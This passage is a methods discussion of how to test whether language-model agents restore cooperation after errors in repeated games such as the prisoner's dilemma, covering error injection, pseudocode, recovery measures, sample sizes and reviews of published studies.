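| Error in round 10 | What the agent sees | Quickest way back to cooperation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's cooperation comes out as a defection | An unprovoked defection | Keep cooperating | Leniency |
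| The program wrongly tells the agent that the partner defected | An unprovoked defection | Keep cooperating | Leniency |
| The program wrongly tells the partner that the agent defected | An unprovoked defection in round 11 | Keep cooperating | Leniency |
| The agent's cooperation comes out as a defection | Its own defection, then retaliation in round 11 | Cooperate in rounds 11 and 12 | Accepting retaliation |

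Only the last error looks different to the agent. Tit for tat responds only to the agent's moves, so a false report of a defection leads to the same later play as a real one. False reports therefore add little to a test in which the partner plays tit for tat. They matter more if the partner also responds to its own past moves, as win-stay, lose-shift does, or if two language models can argue about what happened.

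The program can introduce one planned error or many random ones. A planned error happens at the same point for every model, but researchers cannot use it to test how a model copes with a second error during recovery. They can test this with random errors, but the games are then hard to compare. If each player has a 5 percent error rate, about 13 percent of 20-round games contain no errors and about 14 percent contain four or more. Researchers can draw the errors in advance and use the same schedule for every model. Even then, the same error can have opposite effects, because a flip in round 8 turns a cooperative model's move into a defection and a hostile model's move into cooperation.

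Adding errors to only one player's moves makes it easier to see what a model does badly. For example, a model may forgive its partner's errors but retaliate when the partner punishes the model's own errors. Adding errors to both players' moves makes the game more realistic, but a conflict may then have several causes.

### What the agent knows

The prompt can state the error rate, hint that errors happen, or not mention them. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes changed its play, even though no mistakes occurred. Researchers should therefore vary the announcement and the errors separately, including some games with unannounced errors and some with an announcement but no errors.

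The agent may also be told that its own move went wrong, as participants were in the Harvard experiment. If it isn't told, it can still notice the error when the prompt includes its earlier replies, because it can see that it answered C and the record lists D. If the prompt includes only the list of past moves, the agent has no reason to doubt that it chose to defect, so it cannot explain the accident to its partner.

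A researcher might instead list the move the agent intended. The agent then believes it cooperated, but its partner saw a defection, so the implementation error looks to the agent like a misunderstanding.

### Payoffs, messages and logs

A reported payoff can reveal a perception error, because an agent that earned 3 points can infer that its partner cooperated even if the program reports a defection. The partner's score or an accurate running total would also reveal the error.

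The program can hide all scores until the end, or it can base each agent's payoff on the move that agent sees, as Aoyagi and colleagues did with human players. The second method changes the expected payoffs unless the researcher adjusts the table. For a given action by the agent, let u_C be its original payoff against cooperation and u_D its payoff against defection. The adjusted payoffs are

[(1 − ε)u_C − εu_D]/(1 − 2ε) when the agent sees cooperation, and

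[(1 − ε)u_D − εu_C]/(1 − 2ε) when it sees defection.

At ε = 0.05, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become about 5.22, 3.17, 0.78 and −0.17. On average, the agent still earns the original amounts, but it can no longer tell from its score what the partner did.

Messages cause a different problem. If an agent promises to cooperate and the program then flips its move to defection, the partner sees a broken promise and may respond more harshly than it would to the defection alone. Researchers can avoid this by letting agents write only after seeing the round's result, which also gives them a chance to explain. Rewriting the message to match the flipped move, as Liu, Dalton and colleagues did in their stag hunt, makes the accident look deliberate.

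If an experimenter changes an agent's move, the agent's private notes can contradict the new move. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), Tran and Yu tested language models that set prices or traded. They replaced an agent's action for one period but kept the note it had written to itself. The agent could find the contradiction in its own records, though its rival could not see it.

The log must include both the intended and the executed move. If it contains only executed moves and the error rate is 10 percent, a model that always retaliates will seem to forgive 10 percent of defections, because errors turn that share of its retaliations into cooperation. If the program substitutes a defection for an unreadable reply, as Ye and colleagues' program did, the log should mark that too.

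### One round in pseudocode

The following pseudocode keeps the two kinds of error separate. As in Mahadew and Shock's model, errors strike each player independently.

```
# Before the game, using a saved random seed
for each player i and round t:
    exec_error[i][t] = (random() < eps_exec)
    perc_error[i][t] = (random() < eps_perc)

# Round t, with players A and B
for i in (A, B):
    reply[i]    = ask(i, record[i])
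    intended[i] = read_action(reply[i])   # if unreadable, ask again;

# if that fails, stop and log it
for i in (A, B):
    if exec_error[i][t]:
        executed[i] = opposite(intended[i])
    else:
        executed[i] = intended[i]

for i in (A, B):
    j = other_player(i)
    if perc_error[i][t]:
        seen[i] = opposite(executed[j])
    else:
        seen[i] = executed[j]
    shown_payoff[i] = adjusted_payoff(executed[i], seen[i])
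    add_to(record[i], executed[i], seen[i], shown_payoff[i])
    if tell_own_errors and exec_error[i][t]:
        add_to(record[i], "An accident reversed your move.")

log(t, reply, intended, executed, seen, shown_payoff,
    exec_error, perc_error)
```

Each agent sees only its own record, while the log contains everything. If eps_perc is zero, only implementation errors remain and the adjusted payoffs equal the original ones. To introduce a single planned error, the researcher fills in the schedule by hand.

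If both rates are 5 percent, a player sees a move other than the one its partner intended in 9.5 percent of rounds. The figure is slightly below 10 percent because two errors on the same move cancel out.

### Flips in strategies that models wrote

Willis, Du and colleagues (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, 2025) tested how noise affects strategies that language models had written in advance. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then had GPT-4o turn the descriptions into Python programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and the third presented the game as a real situation, such as trade negotiations.

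Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In noisy matches, each move had an independent 10 percent chance of flipping. Willis and colleagues used Axelrod, a Python library for such tournaments. According to *Include noise*, a page in the library's documentation, the flip happens after a player has delivered its move, so the flips are implementation errors.

With the default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points per round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. At this error rate, two unconditional cooperators would earn 2.89, and two players who tossed coins would earn 2.25. The strategies' lower score suggests long periods of mutual defection. Scores for GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell less, from 3.00 to 2.62. With the real-world prompt, scores for Claude's cooperative strategies fell from 2.64 to 2.51.

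### Which attitude takes over

Willis and colleagues also simulated competition between the three attitudes with a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population. It starts with 12 players, each with a fixed attitude. For every match, each player randomly picks one of the 25 strategies for its attitude. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation copies one player, and players with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied. The copy replaces a player chosen at random, regardless of payoff. These steps repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

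If all attitudes earned the same, the share of runs in which each took over would equal its share of the starting population. The aggressive attitude would take over in 33 percent of runs that start with four players of each kind, and in 67 percent of runs that start with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models, using the same match length and error rate but 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over with the default prompt. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Willis and colleagues.

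| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, 10% flips | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If all attitudes earned the same | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

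For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive populations won 2 percent of runs without noise and 24 percent with it. Noise removed much of the disadvantage of aggression but did not make it an advantage, since 24 percent is still below the 33 percent expected if attitude made no difference. The other two prompts gave some exceptions. With the real-world prompt, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies won 40 percent of noisy runs from an equal start and 77 percent from an aggressive majority.

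Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players by disguising their defections as accidents. If so, aggressive strategies should earn more against cooperative ones when noise flips some moves. With the default prompt, noise raised their payoff by only 0.03 points per round for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.08 for GPT-4o. Even these gains may not come from disguise, since the flips alone raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 1.29. The gains were larger with the real-world prompt, at 0.18 and 0.24 points.

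The published payoffs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be used to calculate how likely each type of player was to produce a copy in a population with equal numbers of each type. Without noise, a cooperative player was about 1.65 times as likely to do so as an aggressive one. With noise, it was only about 1.24 times as likely, mainly because cooperative and neutral players earned much less from each other.

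Zúñiga Bolívar measures robustness by how much noise reduces the share of runs that cooperative players win. Averaged over the three prompts, that share fell by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference between the models is not statistically significant. The measure leaves out neutral players, who behave almost exactly like cooperative ones. Their share of wins fell by about 11 points for the newer model and rose by 1 for the older one. As a result, the share won by aggressive players rose by an average of 17 points for the newer model and 12 for the older one. The newer model does not look more robust when judged by this increase in aggressive wins.

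The 500 runs also reuse the same written strategies, so they do not show how much the results would change if a model wrote new ones. In the newer study, each company's model also turned its own strategies into code. Differences between companies may therefore partly reflect how well their models program.

### Why written strategies can differ from live play

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (2025), a three-page version of their study without the noisy matches, Willis, Du and Leibo explain why they asked models to write programs instead of choosing single moves. Models that choose one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. A program can search the whole history for these patterns, and people can inspect it before use. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a follow-up by Willis, Du and others, adds that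 developers can reject dangerous strategies at that stage.

But a model that plays live may not follow its strategy. A program applies the same rule in round 900 as in round 1, whereas a live model reads a new prompt every round and may respond to the prompt's wording or layout, or to its own earlier moves. Sampling also adds randomness to live play, on top of the program's flips. However, a live model can recognise a situation it had not planned for, while a written strategy can handle accidents only if its author thought of them. Translating a strategy into code can also change it.

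A low score in the noisy tournaments therefore shows that a model wrote fragile strategies, but the same model might still restore cooperation if it could see the conflict as it developed. To compare written strategies with live play, a researcher could have a model write a strategy, then have the model itself play against the same partner with the same schedule of errors. At each live move, the researcher can also give the written program the same history and record whether it makes the same choice as the model.

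### Single scripted shocks

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, introduced one planned defection into a market game. Two Gemini Pro agents each chose a quantity to produce, and the more they produced in total, the less both earned per unit. The agents settled on the cooperative quantity of 3.75 each. In round 6 the researchers set one agent's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable response to 3.75. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, a clear concession, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

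The increase to 5 is weak evidence of punishment. An agent that cared only about its profit in that round would have produced about 4.69 against a partner producing 5.625, so self-interest accounts for three quarters of the increase. The return to 3.75 is better evidence of forgiveness, because the most profitable response to 2.5 would have been 6.25. But the partner's concession made forgiving easier, and the test did not show whether the agent would have resumed cooperation if the partner had gone back to 3.75 instead. The prompt may also have mattered, since in the study's other game it included instructions to match cooperative bids and punish exploitation.

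The timing of the shock also matters. In another run of the market game, an agent began producing more in round 9 of 10 because the end was near. If a defection had been scripted for round 8, it would have been hard to tell whether the agent was retaliating or responding to the approaching end of the game.

*Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (Yildirim, 2025) used two scripted tests for the prisoner's dilemma, with evolved programs rather than language models as players. In the first, the partner defects in round 10 and otherwise cooperates. In the second, the partner plays tit for tat and the script turns the player's own move in round 10 into a defection. The player passes this second test if cooperation returns within two rounds. One program resumed cooperation two rounds after the partner's defection but never recovered from its own accidental defection, so testing one kind of error does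 not show how a player handles the other.

To measure the effect of a shock, researchers also need to know what would have happened without it. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent to change its action in one copy, and continued both copies with the same random seeds. When they forced no change, the copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls to the researchers' own server, but in only 23 to 45 percent of calls to OpenAI's service. With such a service, researchers need more pairs of copies to distinguish the effect of the shock from chance.

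Tran and Yu also compared each response with what a rival maximising only its current profit would do. When one copy of GPT-5.2 cut its price by 10 percent, the other matched the full cut, whereas the profit-maximising rival would have matched only 37 percent of it. To check that the test could detect punishment, they ran it on agents they had instructed to punish. A test with a one-period shock would still miss an agent that retaliates only against repeated defections.

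Adding a shock in the opposite direction can reveal that a response has been misread as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, studied 1,024 pairs of simple learning programs that set prices. After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, which looks like punishment. But the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs after a forced increase, which should have benefited it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the closest equivalent is to force one cooperative move during mutual defection, because players who are both cooperating have no friendlier move to make.

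### A recommended set of conditions

The following conditions cover the main kinds of error. All except the misreport use implementation errors or none.

| Condition | Partner | Added errors | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-noise control | Tit for tat and a copy of the model | None | How the model plays without added errors |
| Announcement only | Tit for tat | None, but the prompt states a 5% error rate | The effect of the wording |
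| Partner's slip | Tit for tat | One flip of the partner's move | Leniency |
| Own slip | Tit for tat | One flip of the model's move | Whether it accepts retaliation |
| Misreport | A copy of the model, with messages after each round | One false report, with payoffs that do not reveal it | Recovery when the players saw different things |
| Repeated errors | Tit for tat and a copy of the model | 5% for each player, announced in half the games | Recovery when new errors can interrupt it |
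| Exploitation | Always defect and an alternator | 5% for each player, announced in half the games | Whether others can exploit the model's forgiveness |

Models make errors even in the no-noise control. Huynh and colleagues found that, without added noise, models departed from the closest simple rule in 7 to 21 percent of their moves. Not all of those departures were accidents, but they could easily make an added error rate of 1 percent hard to detect.

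Without exploiting partners in the test, a model that always cooperated would look ideal, because it never retaliates after an accident. The test needs more than one type of exploiter. Tit for two tats, for example, resists a partner that always defects but not one that alternates between defecting and cooperating.

Scripted partners follow the same rule whichever model they face. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 of them for this reason, including always defect, grim trigger and generous tit for tat with g = 0.1. Researchers can also replace the model with a scripted player to check the test itself. After a single flipped move against a tit-for-tat partner, another tit-for-tat player should keep alternating defections with it until the game ends, while a player that always cooperates should return to mutual cooperation within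 two rounds. Any other result means there is a fault in the test program.

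## How to measure recovery, and how long a test must run

Suppose two players cooperate in every round of a thousand-round game without errors. Their record fits always cooperate, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift equally well, because all five strategies start by cooperating and keep cooperating as long as both players do.

This holds for all 15 pairings of the five strategies. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two strategies only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and unbroken cooperation is certain under all five. An observer who thought grim trigger and generous tit for tat equally likely before the game has no reason to change that view afterwards, whether the game lasted ten rounds or ten million. The strategies differ in what they do after CD, DC and DD, but the observer has seen only what the players do after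 CC.

Zúñiga Bolívar's noise-free matches in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) come close to this situation. For three of the four models, cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time, both within and between the two groups, so the matches hardly distinguished strategies that were supposed to differ. The exception was GPT-5.4 Mini, whose neutral strategies cooperated with each other 88 percent of the time.

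### What one defection reveals

The table shows what a player does in rounds 11 to 13 after nine rounds of mutual cooperation and one of three disturbances. In the first two, the partner follows a script and cooperates in all other rounds. In the third, the partner plays tit for tat.

| Strategy | Partner defects in round 10 | Partner defects in rounds 10 and 11 | Player's own move flips in round 10 |
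|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | C, C, C | C, C, C |
| Tit for tat | D, C, C | D, D, C | C, D, C |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | D with probability 2/3, then C, C | D with probability 2/3 twice, then C | C, then D with probability 2/3, then C |
| Grim trigger | D, D, D | D, D, D | C, D, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, D | D, C, C | D, C, D |

A single defection by the partner does not distinguish grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, so GPT-4's moves against the script in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* fitted both. A second defection distinguishes them, because win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Flipping the player's own move distinguishes all four deterministic strategies.

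Identifying generous tit for tat takes repeated trials. A player that forgives each defection with probability g = 1/3 would forgive three separate defections in a row only 4 percent of the time, so that result makes g = 1/3 an unlikely explanation. Such a player retaliates two times in three, so it takes eight retaliations in a row to rule out this strategy in favour of plain tit for tat.

### When players know the last round

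A model that defects near a known last round may be refusing to forgive, or it may be responding to the approaching end, as in Yao and colleagues' market game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* shows how large this end effect can be in ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma, whose length the prompt stated. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. If the partner's move flipped in round 9, Gemini 3 Pro would look unforgiving every time, because its only chance to return to cooperation would be in round 10, when it never cooperated.

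The same study calls Gemini 3 Pro a grudge-holder and compares it to grim trigger, because it cooperated after only 2.8 percent of its partners' defections. Tit for tat and grim trigger both never cooperate right after a defection, so that figure cannot show which one the model resembles. The two strategies differ in what they do once the partner returns to cooperation. The study reports that the model cooperated 77.5 percent of the time after a partner cooperated, but this figure includes rounds before anyone had defected, and the planned defection in round 10 lowers it. A model that reciprocated perfectly for nine rounds and then defected could reach at most 89 percent.

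Hiding the game's length from the players avoids much of the collapse in cooperation near the end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 15 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the current round number but not the total. The models cooperated 94.5 percent of the time in rounds 1 and 2 and 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15, with no collapse at the end.

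These figures leave out empty answers. Counting those answers lowers cooperation to 76 percent. Most of that decline comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, which used up its limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer in 78 percent of its rounds. The program recorded each empty answer as a defection, and an earlier version of the paper described the model's play as "strategic defection timing". On any measure of recovery, this model would have appeared nearly incapable of forgiving.

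If the agents have to know the game's length, researchers can introduce the error early and compare each round with the same round of a game without the error. They can also run the test both with and without a known length. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses a known number of rounds in one setting and an arbitrary number in the other.

### What to measure

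The table applies five measures to strategies whose behaviour is known exactly. The first two columns of figures assume a single slip between two users of the same strategy. The other columns assume very long games with 5 percent implementation errors. "Payoff lost to noise" is the drop from 3 points per round. "Loss to an exploiter" is how much less the player earns against a constant defector than it would by always defecting too.

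| Strategy | Repaired within 3 rounds | Average recovery time | Long-run cooperation | Payoff lost to noise | Loss to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 70% | 3 | 87.5% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 2 | 86.5% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Tit for tat | 0% | Never | 50% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Grim trigger | 0% | Never | 5% | 1.85 | 0.00 |

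Without the last column, a strategy of always cooperating would look like perfect forgiveness. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in language models. Five small open models played 30-round games against four opponents that used chance, some generous and some designed to extort a larger share of the points, with 50 games for each opponent. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. It also cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance". A test that measured only cooperation after a defection would have rated the model very forgiving.

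The rates of cooperation after each of the four outcomes are still the most informative set of numbers, because they show which outcomes prolong a conflict. A player with a high P(C|CD) and a low P(C|DC), for instance, usually forgives a partner's defection but usually keeps defecting after defecting on a cooperating partner. However, these rates don't distinguish a partner's first defection from its tenth, so researchers should count first defections separately.

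The share of errors repaired within k rounds is easier to interpret, but it depends on k. If errors continue at 5 percent, two tit-for-tat players return to mutual cooperation within 10 rounds after 33 percent of errors, and within 30 rounds after 64 percent. Neither player forgives the error. They return to cooperation because a later error happens to end the echo of retaliation. A measure with a long window therefore counts these lucky returns as recovery, unless the program stops adding errors after the first.

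Average recovery time can mislead because recovery times vary widely. With g = 1/3, one error between generous players causes (1 − g)/g = 2 retaliations on average, but a third of errors cause none and about 9 percent cause six or more. A single long feud is therefore weak evidence of how generous the players are. If some conflicts never end, recovery time has no finite average, and the median and the share of conflicts repaired are more useful.

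Long-run cooperation, as a measure, reflects both how often conflicts start and how long they last. Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ by only one point on this measure, although they recover in different ways and have different weaknesses. Measuring the payoff lost to noise requires both players' scores, because a player who keeps defecting against a forgiving partner after an accident may gain from the noise.

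Jung and colleagues also record the round in which a player first defects. In human games this helps show cooperation unravelling from the end, but they found it less clear for language models, which sometimes switch back and forth or defect early by chance. It is a poor measure of recovery because it leaves out everything after the first defection. With a 5 percent error rate, even an unconditional cooperator defects at least once in 40 percent of ten-round games.

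### How many rounds and how many games

With two players, n rounds and an error rate of ε per move, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)²ⁿ. For ten rounds, this is 64 percent at ε = 0.05 and 18 percent at ε = 0.01. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes 30 rounds at the higher rate and 150 at the lower one. Even then, the error may come too close to the end of the test to show how the players respond.

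Estimating a response takes far more data than seeing one error. To estimate a probability p to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs about

1.96²p(1 − p)/0.05²

independent observations of the situation. The number is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 385. At p = 0.1 it is 139.

How many rounds this takes depends on how often the situation arises. The table gives the figures for long games between two generous players with g = 1/3.

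| Previous round | Share of rounds, 5% errors | Rounds needed | Share of rounds, 1% errors | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 76.6% | 503 | 94.3% | 409 |
| CD | 10.9% | 3,520 | 2.8% | About 13,700 |
| DC | 10.9% | 3,520 | 2.8% | About 13,700 |
| DD | 1.6% | 24,640 | 0.08% | About 463,000 |

With a 5 percent error rate, collecting 385 observations after CD would take 35 games of 100 rounds or about 460 games of ten rounds. Short games need more rounds in total because players start by cooperating and the game often ends before an error occurs.

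These figures are valid only if the observations are independent, which they rarely are within one game. A language model's prompt includes its own earlier moves, so one decision to retaliate can influence the next ten. Games also differ from each other, because an early accident can make one game hostile and have no effect on another.

A standard correction from survey statistics multiplies the required number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per game and r is the correlation between them. A 100-round game gives about 11 observations after CD. If r is 0.2, the factor is 3, and the researcher needs 105 games instead of 35. If the model always responds the same way within a game, r is 1 and each game counts as one observation, however long it is.

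Liu and colleagues played 756 games of up to 500 rounds, but only three for each combination of model, game and visible history. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 past rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. These figures fit one game with almost complete cooperation and two with almost none, so the average does not describe any of the three games.

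A test of three games can also miss an occasional collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, its cooperation in the traveler's dilemma with 80 visible rounds rose from 17 to 96 percent. At some other history lengths, between 12 and 25 percent of games still collapsed. If one game in eight collapses, there is a 67 percent chance that a test of three games will include no collapse. The researchers used eight games per setting for this test, which lowers that chance to 34 percent.

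Pechon-Elkins and Chun handled the dependence by resampling complete games at random with replacement. They repeated the estimate 2,000 times and used the spread of the results as the margin of error. Using a cautious formula, they calculated that it takes 356 games to distinguish a win rate of 57.2 percent from one of 50 percent. They had only 10 to 18 games for each pair of models, so they made no claims about differences between individual pairs. Ye and colleagues used 30 ten-round games per condition, enough to estimate the share of games with a given outcome to within about 18 percentage points in the worst case.

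### Recoveries cut off by the end

If a game ends during a conflict, the recovery time is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting it as a failure to recover makes players look unforgiving, and dropping it makes recovery look faster than it is.

Suppose two generous players with g = 1/3 play ten rounds, and one error occurs in a random round. They would eventually repair it if play continued, but 29 percent of games end before they do. When they repair it in time, recovery takes 2.2 rounds on average, compared with 3 in a game with no time limit.

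A better method is to divide the number of recoveries by the number of rounds in which a conflict could have ended. Ten such games, with the error in round 1 of the first, round 2 of the second, and so on, together contain an average of 7.05 recoveries and 21.2 rounds in which recovery was possible. The result is 1/3, the true generosity. If the chance of recovery changes over time, researchers can calculate it separately for each round after the error, then multiply the chances of remaining in conflict to get the probability that a conflict lasts a given number of rounds. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times.

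The method assumes that the end of the game is unrelated to the conflict. A random stopping rule meets this assumption, but a known last round does not if players change their behaviour as it approaches.

The number of rounds to play after an error depends on how slow a recovery the test should detect. Eight rounds are enough for a generous pair with g = 1/3 to recover 95 percent of the time. At g = 0.1 it takes 29 rounds, and in a shorter test such a pair could easily look like players who never forgive.

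### How people and GPT-4 coped with disruptions

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard of six trees and up to 64 apples. Players tried to collect as many apples as they could. Regrowth depended on how many apples remained on a tree, and a tree died when someone took its last apple. A bot harvested greedily throughout.

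Each of the nine scenarios included one, two or three sudden losses of apples. In each loss, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of disappearing. Every group played the scenarios in order from mildest to harshest, and only some groups could exchange messages. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and carried the lessons into later scenarios.

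The resilience score compares a disrupted game with a baseline. Let t_d be the time before the disruption, Δt_f the time from there to the worst point, and Δt_r the time from the worst point to the end. If F and R are the average ratios of the disrupted value to the baseline in those two periods, the score is

ρ = (t_d + FΔt_f + RΔt_r)/(t_d + Δt_f + Δt_r).

The paper's formula uses integrals instead of averages, but that would not give a group that lost nothing the intended score of 1. With averages, if a disruption comes at step 100 of 250 and the worst point follows 20 steps later, with F at 0.7 and R at 0.9, then the score is 0.92.

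Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues calculated this for the number of apples, the number of trees, the equality of the harvest, and how regularly players got apples. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. For example, three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6.

People were more resilient than the GPT-4 agents throughout, and messages helped people only modestly. GPT-4 agents without messages did much worse as the scenarios got harder. Those with messages did well in several intermediate scenarios but still declined when losses were both frequent and large.

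In a second experiment, people played for 1,000 steps, four times as long, with slower regrowth. Those who could talk scored at least 0.79 in all nine scenarios. These games ended with about 25 percent of the apples and 60 percent of the trees left. The researchers did not run this version with GPT-4 agents because those groups had used up all the apples before step 250.

The choice of baseline makes the gap harder to interpret. The original method, in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), compares a system with its own performance under normal conditions. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues instead used one shared baseline to compare groups. With a shared baseline, a group that always overharvests scores low even if the disruptions have no effect, so part of GPT-4's deficit may come from overharvesting that would have happened anyway. The study is also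 indirect evidence about forgiveness, because the disruptions were losses of apples rather than defections or misunderstandings.

The choice of indicator also matters. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses each agent's total consumption as its indicator instead of the number of trees. In the prisoner's dilemma, the indicator can determine whether players seem to have recovered. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in round 5 of 20, and they alternate defections until the end. Their score is 0.87 when measured by joint payoff, which looks like a fairly good recovery, but only 0.20 when measured by mutual cooperation. After the same mistake, two win-stay, lose-shift players would score 0.96 on joint payoff and 0.90 on mutual cooperation.

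### Long games or supplied histories

Researchers can avoid waiting for rare situations by describing them in the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did. Collecting 385 responses to mutual defection this way takes 385 questions instead of the 24,640 rounds of play in the table above. The answers are also independent, because each comes from a fresh conversation.

Measured recovery can depend heavily on how much history the prompt supplies, so an experiment that describes only one round can miss it. When Ufeoshi and colleagues told Mistral Large 3 only that its partner had just exploited it, both agents defected in all 30 trials. When they also described the round before, both agents cooperated in 103 of 480 trials. Nearly all of these were among the 120 trials in which the earlier round had been mutual cooperation, a rate of up to 86 percent in that group.

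Supplied histories may also describe games that a model would never have produced, and the model has no earlier reasoning of its own to draw on. A single answer doesn't show a recovery either. Calculating a recovery time from the four response probabilities requires assuming that the model ignores everything before the last round.

Long games can show what single answers can't, such as how a model handles a second error during a recovery or whether trust slowly declines. But they are expensive to run, and a few of them give little information about how often a model recovers.

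A compromise is to give the model a history of ten rounds of mutual cooperation, introduce one error, and have it play 30 more rounds against a tit-for-tat partner without further errors. About 97 such games, or 2,910 rounds, would be enough to estimate the share of errors repaired to within 10 percentage points. Researchers could then run a smaller number of long games from the start, with repeated errors, to check whether the model responds to conflict in the same way when it has played the earlier rounds itself.
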